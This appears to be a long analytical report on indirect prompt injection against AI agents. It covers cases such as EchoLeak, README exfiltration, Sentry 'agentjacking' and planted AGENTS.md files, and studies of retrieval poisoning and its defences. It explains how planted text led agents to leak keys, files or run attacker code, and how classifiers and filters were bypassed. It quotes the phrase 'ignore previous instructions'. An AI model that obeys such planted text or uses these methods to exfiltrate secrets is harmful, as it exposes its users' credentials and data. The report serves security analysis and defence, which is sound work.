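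Six months before Noma's report, the security company Backslash had warned Upstash about a broader version of the problem. Pik (2025) wrote in *External Data Sources + MCP Servers = Potential New Risks* that Backslash had found ways to poison AI-written code through Context7's outside sources. Pik called this a structural issue rather than a vulnerability in Context7, because the service passes strangers' text to agents without controlling how they use it. Backslash sells products for this problem, but the argument is sound. Upstash could close the gap in its rules within five days, but it can't control which files a customer's assistant can read or where the assistant can send them.

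## Which similar attacks use a different route, secret or way out?

RADE and ContextCrush both relied on an MCP server to deliver the planted text. Four other attacks show that this kind of attack doesn't require MCP, semantic search or environment variables. In each, an attacker got a model with access to someone else's private data to read planted text, the model followed the instructions in it, and there was a way for the data to get out.

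### One search for both the instruction and the secret

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed that Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's Slack messages, could leak an API key from a private channel. Slack has since changed the product, so this example is historical.

In an attack on Slack AI, the victim had stored a key in a private channel. The attacker belonged to the same Slack workspace but couldn't read that channel, and posted an instruction in a public one. Slack lets members search public channels they haven't joined, so the victim never had to see the attacker's message. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved both messages and put them in the same prompt. The model followed the instruction and answered with a link that supposedly let the victim log in again. The link contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key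 to the attacker's server.

In the Slack AI attack, the search that found the instruction also found the key, and the victim's browser would send it. Neither reading nor sending the key needed a separate tool, so a host that asked for approval before each tool call would have had no suspicious call to show. However, the victim had to click the link, and the attacker needed an account in the workspace, as in RADE.

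Slack first replied, correctly, that members are meant to be able to search public channels. But the attack worked because text in public channels could steer the model while it handled private text. Slack's parent company, Salesforce, later said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required neither an account nor a click. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats, so anyone who could email an employee could plant text. The employee didn't have to open the email. If they later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the email along with internal material.

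An email written by Aim Labs instructed Microsoft's Copilot to put private information in the address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send the information out. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a limit on where images could load from. Aim Labs got past all three, partly by writing the email as though it were meant for its human reader.

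The attack could expose anything Copilot retrieved for the answer. That would include an API key if someone had emailed one to a colleague, but not the environment variables on the employee's computer. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected. Neither PromptArmor nor Aim Labs published a success rate.

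### A setup guide that the user wants the agent to follow

A README is a file that introduces a software project and usually explains how to install it. Anyone can write one for their own project or propose a change to someone else's. When a user asks an agent to install a project, the agent opens the README without a search.

Users want the agent to follow a README, which makes a malicious instruction there harder to spot than one in an email. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent would send a private file to a stranger because a README contained an instruction to do so.

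The researchers collected README files from 500 GitHub projects, split evenly among five programming languages. One person added a malicious instruction to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked that it looked plausible there. The main experiments used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so these results also describe an older system. For each experiment, the researchers drew a random 200 of the 500 files and repeated this three times.

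The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the private file reached an outside server they ran. Sending the wrong file or a placeholder counted as a failure. The success rate therefore covers obeying the instruction, reading the file and sending it, but not persuading anyone to install the project.

#### Three ways to vary an instruction

Kao and colleagues classified the malicious instructions along three dimensions:

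- **Linguistic disguise** is the wording: a direct command, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team or a company policy.
- **Structural obfuscation** is the location: in the README itself, in a file it links to, or up to five links away.
- **Semantic abstraction** is how much the agent has to work out for itself. The instruction can be an exact command for the terminal, a task in an application, such as uploading a document, or a social action, such as emailing a colleague.

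The agent leaked the file in up to 85% of attempts. Direct commands worked best, and the agent tended to skip suggestions because it treated them as optional. The programming language and the instruction's position in the file made little difference.

Terminal commands and application tasks worked about equally well, but requests to email the file mostly failed. In a smaller test with seven attempts per condition, the agent uploaded the file six times when the instruction was in the README, but emailed it only once. The agent also refused more often when the instruction involved email. Kao and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to see email as risky, but not file transfers. That fits the results, though uploading the file to a stranger does as much harm as emailing it to one.

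Seven attempts are too few to establish exact rates. Six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The small test also undermines the paper's recommendation that agents follow at most one level of links, which Kao and colleagues say would substantially reduce the attack surface. An attacker could easily stay within that limit, where uploads succeeded in six or seven of seven attempts. Uploads succeeded in all seven attempts when the instruction was one or two links away, and in three of seven when it was four or five links away.

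#### Other agents and models

The researchers tested three other agents, and all of them tried to follow the instructions, but none completed the theft. OpenDevin found the right file and wrote a correct command to transfer it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Kao and colleagues call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". That understates the sandbox's role, since blocking outgoing traffic is an ordinary security measure and it kept the file on the machine.

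They also tested four models in a simulation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 150 attempts per model. In 46% to 79% of attempts, the models called a function that would have leaked private data. No data left a machine in these tests, so the rates aren't comparable with the 85%.

None of the experiments involved stealing credentials. An agent could send a .env file in the same way as the file in the study, but a model might be more careful with a file full of keys.

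#### Who noticed the instructions

Fifteen people from a European university, all of whom had used README files before, each reviewed three of the altered ones. None identified the malicious instruction. Readers reported nothing unusual in about 53% of the 45 reviews and complained only about grammar or odd phrasing in 40%. In the rest, they expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous.

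The researchers had asked for sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, and hadn't mentioned security. The task resembles how people normally read a README, but it doesn't show how many instructions a security reviewer would catch.

The researchers also tested automatic detectors on ordinary README files, files with a malicious instruction, and files that linked to one. These are some of the results:

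| Detector | Ordinary files flagged | Files with an instruction flagged | Files linking to an instruction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanCode, a scanner that looks for code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PromptInjection, a scanner for injected instructions | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

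The two scanners were useless here because they flagged ordinary and malicious files equally often. The language models varied widely. GPT-4o caught 90% of the instructions in the README itself, with no false alarms, when given a short prompt asking only whether the file was safe. Kao and colleagues are therefore too harsh on it when they conclude that no detector was reliable without too many false alarms. GPT-4o did worse on instructions in linked files, which a detector can't find if it reads only the first file. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the samples were small.

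### A false error report

The newest of the four attacks targeted coding tools in use in mid-2026. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 9, 2026) describes how a stranger could use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, to get an agent to run their code. Tenet named the attack agentjacking and called it a new class, though it is a form of indirect prompt injection that uses a new route.

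Websites that use Sentry include a key in their public code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key, called a DSN, lets its holder submit reports but not read them. Anyone who looks at the website's code can copy the key and submit a false report.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an attacker formats a false report to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved issues in Sentry, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server. The report recommends a command, which the agent runs with the developer's full privileges. A separate command-line tool does the damage, while the MCP server, as in ContextCrush, only supplies the text.

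In Tenet's test, the command downloaded and ran a program from a public registry of software packages. Once such a program is running, the attack no longer depends on the model, because the program can read the environment variables and send them out itself. The keys never have to appear in the agent's prompt. Claude had several chances to stop during the RADE key theft, but here the model makes only one important decision, whether to run a command that looks like the diagnostic steps developers run every day.

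According to the security company Propelex, Tenet's program confirmed that it could reach environment variables, Amazon cloud credentials and private repository addresses, among other things, then sent limited metadata back to Tenet. The test therefore also showed that the program could send data out.

#### What the 85% and the 2,388 count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations where an attacker could plant text because their public Sentry keys accepted false reports. This count doesn't measure how many of them use a coding agent, connect it to Sentry and let it run commands.

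The 85% is a success rate from Tenet's tests. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as the rate of successful exploitation "against injected errors" in controlled tests on more than 100 organisations and across several widely used coding assistants. The tests did not cover all 2,388 organisations, so the 85% can't be used to work out how many of them are vulnerable.

It's less clear what the 85% is a percentage of. If Tenet counted only reports that an agent had read, the figure measures how often agents obeyed. If it counted every report it submitted, the figure also depends on how often agents read them, and would be much more alarming. The first is more likely, since it would be surprising if 85% of organisations had an agent working through their Sentry errors during the test.

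Sources also differ on what the "more than 100" counts. The Hacker News says it is the number of organisations tested, while Tenet's report says that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* says that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. If 100 is the number of successes, Tenet must have made more attempts than that.

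The 85% success rate in the agentjacking tests matches the highest rate in the README study, but an attack in those tests succeeded when the agent ran a harmless program, whereas the README study required the private file to reach an outside server.

According to Muncaster, the agents, which included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet would need to publish success rates with and without that instruction to show how much it helps.

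#### Sentry's reply

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, 2026. According to Forkast's summary of Tenet's account, Sentry's leadership acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry did turn on a filter that blocks one specific piece of text. Hackread says this text came from Tenet's own test, so an attacker could avoid the filter by writing something else. The security company Hyrax (2026) says Sentry also pointed to protections run by the companies that supply the models.

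Sentry has a point, because it can't keep the key secret when visitors' browsers need it, and it can't easily tell a false crash report from a real one. But it controls how its MCP server presents reports to agents. It could mark the text as coming from outside, or remove the formatting that made it look like Sentry's own advice. Either change would make the attack much less convincing, though agents might still obey.

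A later attack by Tenet shows how such a label could get lost. SecurityWeek reports that Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a crafted error report and presented the false fix as its own recommendation. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. A check on the advice's sender would have passed, because the advice now came from Sentry's product.

Other services that accept text from outsiders could have the same weakness. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* mentions support tickets and GitHub issues, and Forkast cites a report that the monitoring and task-tracking products Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira show the same pattern.

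### Which attacks involve semantic search

EchoLeak clearly involves semantic search, because Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email as relevant to an employee's question. The Slack AI attack probably does too, but the attacker's message named the same key as the victim's question, so an ordinary word search could also have found the message.

In the README attack, the agent opens a file it has been told to use, and in agentjacking it asks for a list of unresolved errors. Neither attack needs the planted text to rank above anything else, so their success rates can't show how often a planted record would come up in a search.

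| | Slack AI (2024) | EchoLeak (2025) | README files (2026) | Agentjacking (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write the text | A member of the workspace | Anyone who could email an employee | A project's owner or a contributor | Anyone who copied the website's public key |
| How the model received it | Search of Slack messages | Search of company data | The agent opened the file or its links | Sentry's MCP server returned it with other errors |
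| What it exposed | An API key in a private channel | Emails, documents and chats | A private file | Environment variables and other credentials were within reach |
| Way out | A link the victim had to click | An image that loaded automatically | File transfer, upload or email | A program the agent downloaded and ran |
| What researchers measured | One demonstration, no rate | A demonstration, no rate | File sent in up to 85% of attempts | 85% success in running test code |
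| Semantic search | Probably | Yes | No | No |

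## Has this happened to real victims?

No published account of these attacks, from RADE to agentjacking, reports a real victim losing keys to a criminal. The documented case closest to a crime occurred in October 2026, when Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing malware. The agent was following instructions in a planted file.

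### Four grades of evidence

The cases fall into four grades, according to how close they came to a real theft:

| Grade | What it establishes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | The attack can work on a machine that researchers set up | RADE, TRADE, the README study |
| Flaw in a live service | A product with real users could have carried the attack | Slack AI, EchoLeak, ContextCrush |
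| Test that reached real organisations' agents | Agents outside the researchers' control ran the researchers' code | Agentjacking, the llms.txt test |
| Theft by a criminal | A victim lost a secret to an attacker | None of these cases |

The October incident falls between the last two grades, because the attacker appears to have been real but the theft never happened.

Higher-graded evidence can be weaker on some points, such as how often an attack succeeds. The README study could give a success rate because the researchers ran every attempt themselves, whereas a test on strangers' agents usually reveals only the agents that acted.

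To prove a theft, an investigator would have to connect a specific planted text to a specific stolen key. The agent's log would need to contain the text in a tool result, a later call that read the key, and another call that sent it out. The investigator would also need a sign that an outsider received the key, such as requests made with it from an unfamiliar address. Misuse of the key isn't enough without the log, because keys leak in many other ways.

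### A planted file in a Downloads folder

An AGENTS.md file contains a project's instructions for coding agents, such as how to run its tests. Codex, Cursor and other agents read it when they start work in a folder. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read it if the folder has no instruction file of Claude Code's own type, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

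Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes an agent that tried to install a known malicious software package. The instruction was in a customer's Downloads folder, in an AGENTS.md file written to look like ordinary engineering notes. Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any code ran.

The malware is the best evidence in any of these cases that the attacker was a criminal, since a researcher running a harmless test would have no reason to use it. But the agent read the file automatically because someone had started the agent in that folder, not because it found the file through a search. The file's instructions were also to install malware, not to read environment variables and send them out.

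It's unclear how much harm the package would have done. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that it belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, yet the planted instructions used a macOS feature to start the installation.

Nobody knows how the file reached the folder. According to the report's subtitle, attackers are dropping such files there from the web, but Forever Security showed only that a website could do this. The news site BleepingComputer tried the company's test page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved its file without asking, though they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Outsiders can't rule out that someone at the company saved the original file by mistake.

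Forever Security then ran the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine and reported success in more than 90% of attempts. As David points out, most of those attempts used a harmless substitute for the real package, which ran once. In a separate test, the company wrote its own instruction file for Claude Code, which leaked a login token about half the time. These results are laboratory demonstrations, though they appear in the same report as a real incident.

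The company's figures on how many people are exposed are also hard to interpret. It reports that half of the companies it measured had employees using coding assistants, and elsewhere that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder. If both figures cover the same companies, nearly every company with a coding assistant would need to have someone who starts it in Downloads. Cornelißen cautions that nobody has independently checked the company's numbers.

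### Packages that nobody had registered

Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to the site for AI agents. Researcher Alon Hertz checked 6,214 domains owned by big technology firms, Fortune 500 companies and defence contractors, and found 8,265 such files. On 120 sites, the files named software packages or web domains that nobody had registered, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

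Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages under them that contacted a server when installed. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and dozens from other organisations followed. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, says these records identified Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

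The test shows that agents inside real companies install software because a document names it. A person may have approved some installations, since a command from a supplier's documentation looks normal. Hertz's packages took no secrets, but malicious ones could have read the environment variables and sent them out.

However, the companies had written the text themselves, and nobody had planted an instruction in it. The unregistered names came from ordinary causes such as abandoned projects and copying errors. An attacker could have exploited these mistakes without writing anything for a model to obey. The test also gives no success rate, because an agent that read a file but installed nothing would not have contacted the server.

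Accounts of the test differ in some details. The Japanese report *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) gives a figure of 8,565 files and says a package ran within four minutes. It also reports a real malicious package connected to Clerk, a login service. If a criminal registered that package, attackers had already found the same gap, but researchers were registering such names too. The package's existence also doesn't show that an agent installed it.

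### Keys on a forum for agents

Moltbook is a public forum, launched in January 2026, where only AI agents can post directly. It would be a natural place for this kind of theft, because agents there read text from strangers and may hold their owners' keys. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of activity up to February 5, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They searched the text for patterns that might indicate a security problem:

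| Pattern | Matches | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | 572 | 101 |
| Attempts to manipulate agents | 5,105 | 1,605 |
| Environment variables | 5,818 | 728 |
| Hidden instructions | 87 | 58 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the 572 matches as evidence of leaks, but they don't report whether any was a working key. A pattern for API keys matches any text with the right form, including invented keys, tutorial examples and cancelled keys. A single string could also account for many of the matches, because just over half of all comments on the forum were exact copies.

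The count of manipulation attempts has a similar problem, because phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" appear in warnings about attacks and in jokes as well as in attacks. A separate detector in the same study classed 3.7% of 15,915 apparent attacks, or about 590, as prompt injection. The two searches used different definitions, but the gap between 590 and 5,105 suggests that the total depends heavily on the choice of keywords.

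A few accounts also dominated the results. One agent produced 8,118 matches for environment variables, network addresses and internal web addresses, about 65% of all matches in those categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some operators were running automated tools to extract credentials. That is possible, but an agent that only posts technical logs could produce similar numbers.

To prove a theft, a researcher would have to show that an agent read a manipulative post and then published a key it had kept private. The study counted manipulative posts and posts containing keys but didn't link them. Since the posts are public, someone could check whether any of the 101 agents posted a key in reply to a manipulation attempt, then ask the owner whether the key was real.

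### Planted instructions on the public web

Studies of the wider web have found few planted instructions, and most of those came from the sites' own operators. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of an October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects copies of public web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

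The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches. They checked the matches and kept 12,075 as genuine instructions to an AI system. The rest, more than half, were harmless text such as tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. The genuine instructions appeared on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of these instructions, and users had placed only 1.8%, for example in forum comments. Common aims across the study were to protect a site's content from AI systems, detect bots and improve someone's reputation. The most frequent instruction was to return random numbers, and none of the ten most frequent was a request for keys or other secrets.

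This search would miss much of what a careful attacker might write. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tried directly to override the model's task, but their search terms favoured that kind of text. The planted sentence in RADE read like a product description and contained no override phrase. The archive covers public web pages, so it can't show what strangers have sent to private Slack workspaces or error-tracking accounts.

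Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports a similar result for 584,107 llms.txt files from a 2026 crawl. Ten files matched patterns for attempts to override a model's instructions. Common Crawl read all ten and found four genuine cases: a security researcher's labelled test, two protests and a policy on AI training. Each file's own author had added the text. The patterns would probably have missed the problem Hertz found, because an ordinary installation command contains no attempt to override anything.

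Hidden text addressed to an AI system can be legitimate. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), a November study of such text on GitHub, separately examines how projects use it to coordinate their own agents.

### Unseen or rare?

A theft of this kind could easily go unnoticed. The agent uses tools its owner installed and permissions its owner granted, so the outgoing message may look like normal work. The attacker can edit or delete the planted text afterwards. The owner may notice only when an unusually large bill arrives, like the one the three developers in Mexico received, and the bill won't show how the key was stolen.

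The companies that run these services can see only part of what happens. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could look for signs of EchoLeak there. Upstash can see which documentation Context7 sent out, but not what a coding assistant did next on a developer's machine. When a company reports no evidence of an attack, how much that tells us depends on whether its records would have shown one.

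Companies may not notice a change to their own files either. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) found llms.txt files at 110 hosting-industry domains and reported that none had a control to detect changes. But the audit could have missed internal monitoring if it examined only public websites.

If one theft in a hundred became public with enough evidence to identify the cause, the chance of seeing no reports after N thefts would be 0.99ᴺ. That is still about 5% when N is 300, so having no reports would be compatible with hundreds of thefts. If half of all thefts became public, five thefts would very probably produce at least one report (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%). The true share is hard to estimate because nobody can count the thefts that went unnoticed.

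Such thefts may also be rare because criminals have easier ways to get keys. They can search public code for the millions of secrets that developers leak there each year. They can also run malicious code directly. Google Cloud describes a file that a code editor reads when someone opens a project folder. The file was meant to get the user to download and run a hidden program, and Google's analysts linked it to a known group of attackers. A post on the programmers' site CoderLegion, *I handed Claude Code the keys*, is weaker evidence, but it describes a self-spreading program that arrives in a software package and runs a credential-stealing tool whenever a developer starts an agent session. Neither method depends on a model obeying a piece of text.

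The attacker behind the AGENTS.md file used text to get an agent to install ordinary malware. If other criminals do the same, investigators may find the malware and record a malicious package as the cause of the theft, without looking for the text that led the agent to install it.

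## Will a planted record be found among many honest ones?

A planted record has no effect until a search returns it, and most searches return only a handful of texts out of thousands or millions. That could be one reason why no theft of this kind is publicly known. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether searches would return a malicious text, using 11 public collections of documents. When the text had no connection to the user's question, it never appeared in the results. With ten extra tokens tuned to match the question, it appeared 94% of the time on average. The planted sentence in RADE fell between these two cases because it was about the right subject but had not been tuned.

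### How a search picks its results

Semantic search usually compares embeddings by their cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, this is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. The result lies between −1 and 1, with higher values meaning a closer match. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. If a question has the embedding (3, 4) and a text has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A text at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

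The search ranks every text by this score and returns the top K, where the system's builder chooses K. It therefore returns a planted record if fewer than K honest texts score higher.

Suppose K is 5 and a planted record has a similarity of 0.30 to the user's question. In a corpus of 100,000 help articles, 200 might score above 0.30, so the planted record would rank 201st and would not reach the model. If the user instead searches a folder of three files, one of which is the planted record, the search returns all three because it has room for five. The planted record would be returned even with a similarity of zero, unless the builder had set a minimum score.

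This limits what the RADE demonstration can show. Radosevich and Halloran don't say how many files were in the database that Claude searched, and they didn't test the planted sentence against honest documents about MCP. If the database held only a few files, the search would have returned the sentence whatever its subject.

### One malicious text against a whole corpus

Chang and colleagues took their 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of tests for search systems. The largest held 8.8 million documents. They picked 100 questions from each collection and added one malicious text to the collection for each question. An attempt succeeded if that text was among the top five results.

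The malicious text told the model to disregard all other information and answer "Yes". The researchers tried it alone, with the user's question in front, and with a short tuned prefix in front. They tuned the prefix by repeatedly querying an embedding model, without seeing its inner workings or the other documents in the corpus. Tuning cost about $0.21 per question for OpenAI's embedding model.

Such a prefix looks like a jumble of words to a person, but it still works because a text's embedding can be close to a question's even if the text makes no sense. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that meaningless strings tuned to resemble a real query often retrieved the same results as the query.

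The malicious text alone never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. The table gives the success rates with a tuned prefix for six of them, and the average for all 11:

| Collection | Search task | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Finding passages | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| ArguAna | Finding arguments | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID | Biomedical search | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
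| Natural Questions | Question answering | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| NFCorpus | Biomedical search | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 11 | | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

Chang and colleagues report "near-100% retrieval". That is accurate for eight of the collections, where a ten-token prefix succeeded at least 97.8% of the time. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, the prefix had to be about 15 tokens long to succeed more than 80% of the time.

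They also describe the attack as working on 11 collections and eight embedding models, but they didn't test every combination. The rates in the table come from one small open model. The researchers compared all eight models only on FiQA, a collection of questions about finance. They report near-perfect results there for models of every size, including commercial ones, but a rate of 80% for OpenAI's model in a related test.

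### Corpus competition

The size of a collection didn't predict how often the attack failed. The tuned text nearly always got into the results for FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, but failed about a quarter of the time on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million.

Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call corpus competition, the similarity between the question and the fifth-best honest document. A planted record has to beat this score when K is 5. On NFCorpus the score averaged about 0.64, and the tuned text always made the top five. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

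ArguAna is hard for a related reason. Its queries are whole arguments, 193 words long on average, and the corpus probably contains several close matches for each. A ten-token prefix may also be too short to capture so much text.

Size still matters within a single corpus, because adding honest documents can raise the fifth-best score but never lower it. The added documents have to be relevant, however. If the question is about payment software, ten good articles about that software might keep a planted record out of the results, but a million documents about cooking will do little.

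An attacker would therefore do better with a subject that few honest texts cover, such as an obscure error message or a new product. MCP was only about four months old when Radosevich and Halloran used it as their trigger. But fewer people search for obscure subjects, so the planted record may rarely be found, even though it competes with few others.

### What the attacker has to guess

The researchers tuned each prefix for one question and one embedding model. A real attacker may know neither.

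The exact wording of the question didn't matter much, so an attacker who can guess what people will ask doesn't have to guess how they will phrase it. When Chang and colleagues used another model to reword the questions, the success rate fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections. The largest drop was on TREC-COVID, to about 44%.

Guessing the wrong embedding model can lower the attack's success rate much more. Prefixes tuned on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked well on other Qwen models, but only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model transferred better, working an average of 74% of the time across the models tested. Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker probably needs some knowledge of the target's model, or a good guess. This may offer little protection in practice, since many companies use one of a few popular models and some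 name theirs in public documentation.

The researchers also call the weakness "universal rather than model-specific". *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. It describes a harder version of the attack, with 10 or 50 tuned texts in corpora of millions of documents, tested on questions the texts had not been tuned for. The share of questions that returned a planted text in the top 20 results varied substantially between embedding models.

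### A fairer comparison

The untuned text in the main experiment was an instruction to answer "Yes" and didn't mention finance, medicine or any other subject in the collections, so a search for medical papers was unlikely to return it. Its zero success rate is therefore weak evidence about planted records like the one in RADE, which was about the same subject as the user's question.

A smaller experiment by Chang and colleagues is closer to that case. They planted texts that gave a false answer to a particular question, with no prefix. These texts reached the top five for 46% of the questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA, another question-answering collection. The experiment used an older embedding model, and the texts contained no instructions. Adding instructions would probably make a text match the question less closely, but even at half these rates, planted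 texts would reach the top five for 23% to 50% of the questions, depending on the collection.

Two studies from November 2026 found that simple on-topic texts rank well in retrieval even when they contain instructions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested documents that repeated the user's question and then gave an unrelated instruction. With five such documents per question and a modern embedding model, at least one reached the top ten results for 100% of the questions on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and 98.8% on NFCorpus.

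The attacker didn't need the whole question. Sung and colleagues also tested documents that contained only a few randomly picked words from it, against a search that combined keywords with an older form of semantic search. For longer questions on SciFact, documents with two of the words reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and those with four did so 89.5% of the time. Someone who knows only the subject of a question could easily guess a few of its words.

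*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of on-topic page containing an instruction, including near copies of honest abstracts and pages that opened with a summary of the subject. Depending on the kind of page and the search method, 59% to 100% of the pages reached the top ten results. The near copies did worst. None of the search methods used a modern embedding model.

Both studies gave the attacker an easier task than Chang and colleagues did in their main experiment. They looked for the planted text in the top ten results instead of the top five, and they used collections of only a few thousand documents, SciFact and NFCorpus, where the tuned prefixes had also worked every time. The two teams share three authors, so their results aren't fully independent. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a planted record needs tuning. A record about the right subject,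 written in roughly the words people use to ask about it, has a reasonable chance of being found.

### Keywords and rerankers

Many search systems use more than embeddings. A hybrid search also scores texts on the words they share with the question. A reranker is a second model that reads the best candidates more carefully and reorders them. Chang and colleagues tested neither and acknowledge that either might weaken their attack.

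*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested hybrid search against an attack that needs two planted documents to appear together in the top five results. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about security, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts (38%) with embeddings alone and in none with hybrid search, probably because the attacker had tuned the documents to match the question's embedding rather than its words.

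When the attacker tuned for both, the rate rose to between 20% and 44%. Thornton ran this test on a sample of 2,000 posts, where the planted documents had less competition, so the rate in the full collection could be lower. But an attacker needs only one document to steal a key, and at least one of the two planted documents had reached the top five in 72% of the original attempts with embeddings alone.

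In the same study, Thornton counted every attack tested on a sample of Wikipedia articles as a failure, even though both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attempts, with or without keywords. The attacks counted as failures because the documents also came up for harmless questions, which makes them easier to notice. But appearing for more questions might help an attacker who wants keys from as many agents as possible.

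Rerankers do not reliably keep out planted texts. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), tuned texts reached the top ten in 73.2% of attempts against a reranker, and in 67.3% against a reranker with hybrid search. Attackers who took these defences into account raised the rates to 79.4% and 71.6%.

A reranker that is a language model can even help the attacker. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, added attack text to product descriptions in a shopping search to get a model to recommend those products. They chose products that normally ranked tenth, and about a fifth dropped out of the top ten at the first search because the added text weakened their match with the customer's query. Plain orders to ignore other instructions did worst. Only 50.5% of products with such text stayed in the top ten in a keyword search, and 68% in an embedding search. With persuasive text written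 by another model, 87% to 98.5% stayed.

The reranker then read whatever the first search had returned, including the planted instructions. When Yin and colleagues skipped the first search to measure this effect alone, plain instructions moved a product from tenth place to about fourth on average. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model known to be easy to attack, so a stronger reranker might resist better. Still, the result shows that adding a language model to check search results also adds another model that can follow instructions planted in them.

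### Rewording, masking and filtering

Chang and colleagues tested three defences that work on the question or the documents, and none of them held up well.

- **Rewording the question** before the search had little effect on most collections. An attacker who tuned the prefix for several wordings at once did about as well as before, or better.
- **Filtering out unnatural text** looked promising at first. The filter used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Honest documents averaged 46.6 and malicious ones 154.1. However, a simple edit brought the malicious texts down to 14.4, which made them look more natural than the honest ones.
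- **Masking random tokens** in each document did nothing. Even with ten tokens hidden, the malicious text always reached the top five. Masking the tuned tokens themselves did help, but a defender wouldn't know which ones they were.

The perplexity filter may be worth trying again with a rule that also flags unusually low scores. This might catch the edited texts, since a score of 14.4 is far below the average for honest documents. It would also flag some repetitive honest documents, and an attacker could aim for a score in the normal range.

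A filter can also look for documents that match the question suspiciously well. Sung and colleagues rejected any document that contained nearly all of the question's important words. This removed every document that repeated the whole question, but it halved search quality on NFCorpus, where questions are short, because good answers also contain the words of a short question. On SciFact, documents that used only four words from the question still got in 78% of the time. A stricter limit stopped most of those but ruined the search on both collections.

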